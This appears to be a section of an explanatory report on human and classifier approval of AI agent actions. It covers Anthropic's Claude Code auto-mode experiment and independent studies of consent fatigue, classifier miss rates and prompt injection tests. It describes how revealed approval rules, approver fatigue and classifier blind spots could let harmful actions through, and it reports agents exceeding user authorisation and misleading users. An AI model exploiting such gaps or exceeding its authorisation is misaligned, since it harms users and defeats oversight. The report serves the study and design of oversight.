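If an agent reveals the rules that trigger approval, an attacker can look for actions the rules don't cover. If the rules are kept at a gateway, outside the text the model reads, the agent has no copy to reveal. AWS's gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that its policies would always deny.

The rules can't be kept completely secret, because the agent must know about tools it may use with approval, and anyone who watches which calls the system holds can infer some of the rules. Designers should assume that the rules will become known and choose rules that will still work. For example, a limit on each payment is much weaker once an attacker knows the figure, unless another rule limits the total.

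## How well people review agent requests: experiment and usage data

An approval step stops a harmful action only if the approver recognises it as harmful. Microsoft's red team reported consent fatigue without measuring it. The largest measurement so far comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

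### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid participants, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

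The participants refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

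| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, these participants were answering every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

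Detection also fell as participants saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits consent fatigue, but each participant saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when the dangerous command appeared or how many participants reached 50 prompts. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, since participants missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

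Several features of the test could have affected the result. The participants had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Their expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

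Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the participants or the classifier refused in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separately reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees, which suggests that the classifier does not block indiscriminately.

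The experiment tests only some of the problems Microsoft's controls are meant to fix. The dangerous command was plainly visible, so the result does not show how people respond to a misleading description. Anthropic did not compare tiered approval with approval of everything. All the tasks involved coding.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts; Anthropic earlier reported 93%. Neither figure proves that they review carelessly. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests, almost as many as someone who approved everything without reading it. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The experiment is much better evidence of reflexive approval because the experimenters knew which command was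 dangerous.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, and the mix of people answering prompts may have changed once users could switch to auto mode.

Users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out how it intends to do a task before it starts, compared with 3% of single prompts. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one to ask for a different approach. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful. A controlled comparison would randomly assign users to see the same harmful step in either a plan or a single prompt.

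Users' settings show more directly that many avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips prompts. A narrow rule can be a considered decision, such as letting the agent run a project's tests, but users who allow any program give up review of actions they have not yet seen.

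*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without checking them, and in 31, the prompt did not give users enough information, with some reports in both groups. One prompt showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, but not what the script would do. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often the same habits cause no harm.

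### Independent studies of approvers

Software practitioners describe their own habits in similar terms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

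Of the same people, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This gives some support to Microsoft's tiers, which would direct attention to the requests that people already consider important. But these figures are self-reported, and an approver who means to check every deletion may still miss one.

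*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured people's decisions on agent requests outside coding. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

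Yan compared three arrangements. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a language model let eight routine actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9%. Showing people fewer requests therefore did not visibly improve detection, but 18 prompts is a short session, and a benefit might appear only in a longer one.

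The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. It did worst, with a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that approval tiers work better when users write them.

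Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were also fairly benign. Among the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is a much smaller mistake than approving a destructive command. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

The next table sets these results beside those of Hossain and colleagues.

| Study | Approvers | Unwanted requests | Share refused |
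|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid participants in a coding study | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers, 20 for each interface | 6 of 12 | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the interface |

Detection was lowest where harmful requests were rarest, possibly because people stop looking for something they almost never find. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. The three studies also differ in tasks, participants and definitions of harm, so the table cannot isolate the effect of rarity. Still, the results suggest that approvers would catch less in ordinary use than participants did in the two smaller studies.

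Hossain and colleagues' participants found the interface that explained the combined effect more demanding than the short description, with average scores of 43.0 and 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire. Each session had only 12 scored decisions, so the trial does not show whether people would keep up the extra effort through a working day.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings rather than approval. In the experiment, 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that was misleading them and were later asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

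The interrupting alert appeared only when there was something to find, which a real system could not guarantee. The paper also describes groups of about 100 people in its method but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. With the second set of sizes, the difference between reminders and alerts is three people. Both kinds of warning appeared while the person was working, and both did better than the single notice by a larger margin.

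### The cost of splitting requests

These findings support Microsoft's advice to ask for approval less often and for better reasons. They also show a possible drawback of splitting compound actions, if each part becomes a separate prompt.

Splitting can help by giving the approver several chances to notice harm. If the approver catches each harmful request with probability p, the probability of catching at least one of k requests is:

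1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Anthropic's overall detection rate of 13.6% per request, three requests give a combined detection rate of about 35%. At the late-session rate of 5%, they give about 14%, roughly the same as a single request at the overall rate. So if the extra prompts tire the approver enough to lower the rate per request to 5%, splitting improves detection by almost nothing.

Even this calculation favours splitting, because it assumes that every part is recognisably harmful by itself, that the approver is equally likely to notice each time, that the three decisions are independent, and that one refusal prevents the harm. None of these is certain. If only one part looks harmful, the approver has only one chance to notice. Someone who has stopped reading is likely to miss all three parts, and a refusal of the third may come after the first two have done damage.

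If an agent makes 20 compound requests in a session and the last one is harmful, the approver reaches it after 19 prompts. If each request is split into three prompts, the approver reaches it after 57. By that point, participants in Anthropic's experiment were catching about 5% of harmful requests.

Splitting a request may still be worthwhile because it can reveal an operation the approver would otherwise not see. Anthropic's experiment could not measure that benefit because its dangerous command was already visible. Designers can keep most of the benefit by showing the parts on one screen and letting low-tier parts run without a prompt.

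### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from its results and, from 14 August 2026, made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. On 22 October, it said it would do the same the following week in most of its other Claude apps on those three plans. According to its documentation, recent versions of Claude Code also start terminal sessions in auto mode on other plans.

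Auto mode shares one principle with Microsoft's guidance. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results so that hostile text in a web page or file does not reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

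In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

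Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, a much higher rate than Anthropic reported. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of task and do not regard the two figures as contradictory. The 89% in Anthropic's experiment likewise applies to clearly dangerous commands.

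Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial cases that Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, used to attack it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

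Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That is a strong result for the whole system, but it is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode or any other permission check.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Claude Code, and automated review lets the agent work longer without interruption. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions. Anthropic also designed the comparison and published it to justify a product decision. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the result would be much more convincing if an independent group repeated the comparison and included harmless commands.

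Microsoft and Anthropic agree that people review poorly when software asks them about everything. Microsoft aims to strengthen human review with fewer, clearer requests, which keeps a person involved who may know facts unavailable to any classifier. Anthropic has a model judge which actions go ahead. This suits long coding sessions, where most actions are routine and an approver soon stops reading, but it is weak by Microsoft's standard because the decision doesn't follow a fixed rule. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and Microsoft's controls could improve that review.

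The experiment does not show which approach is safer for such changes, because it compared a classifier with people answering a stream of ordinary prompts, and Microsoft proposes to stop using people in that way.

Willison accepts Anthropic's argument about fatigue and agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he objects that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against harm hidden in outside software that the agent seems to have good reason to run. He plans to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would leave less for a person or a classifier to catch.
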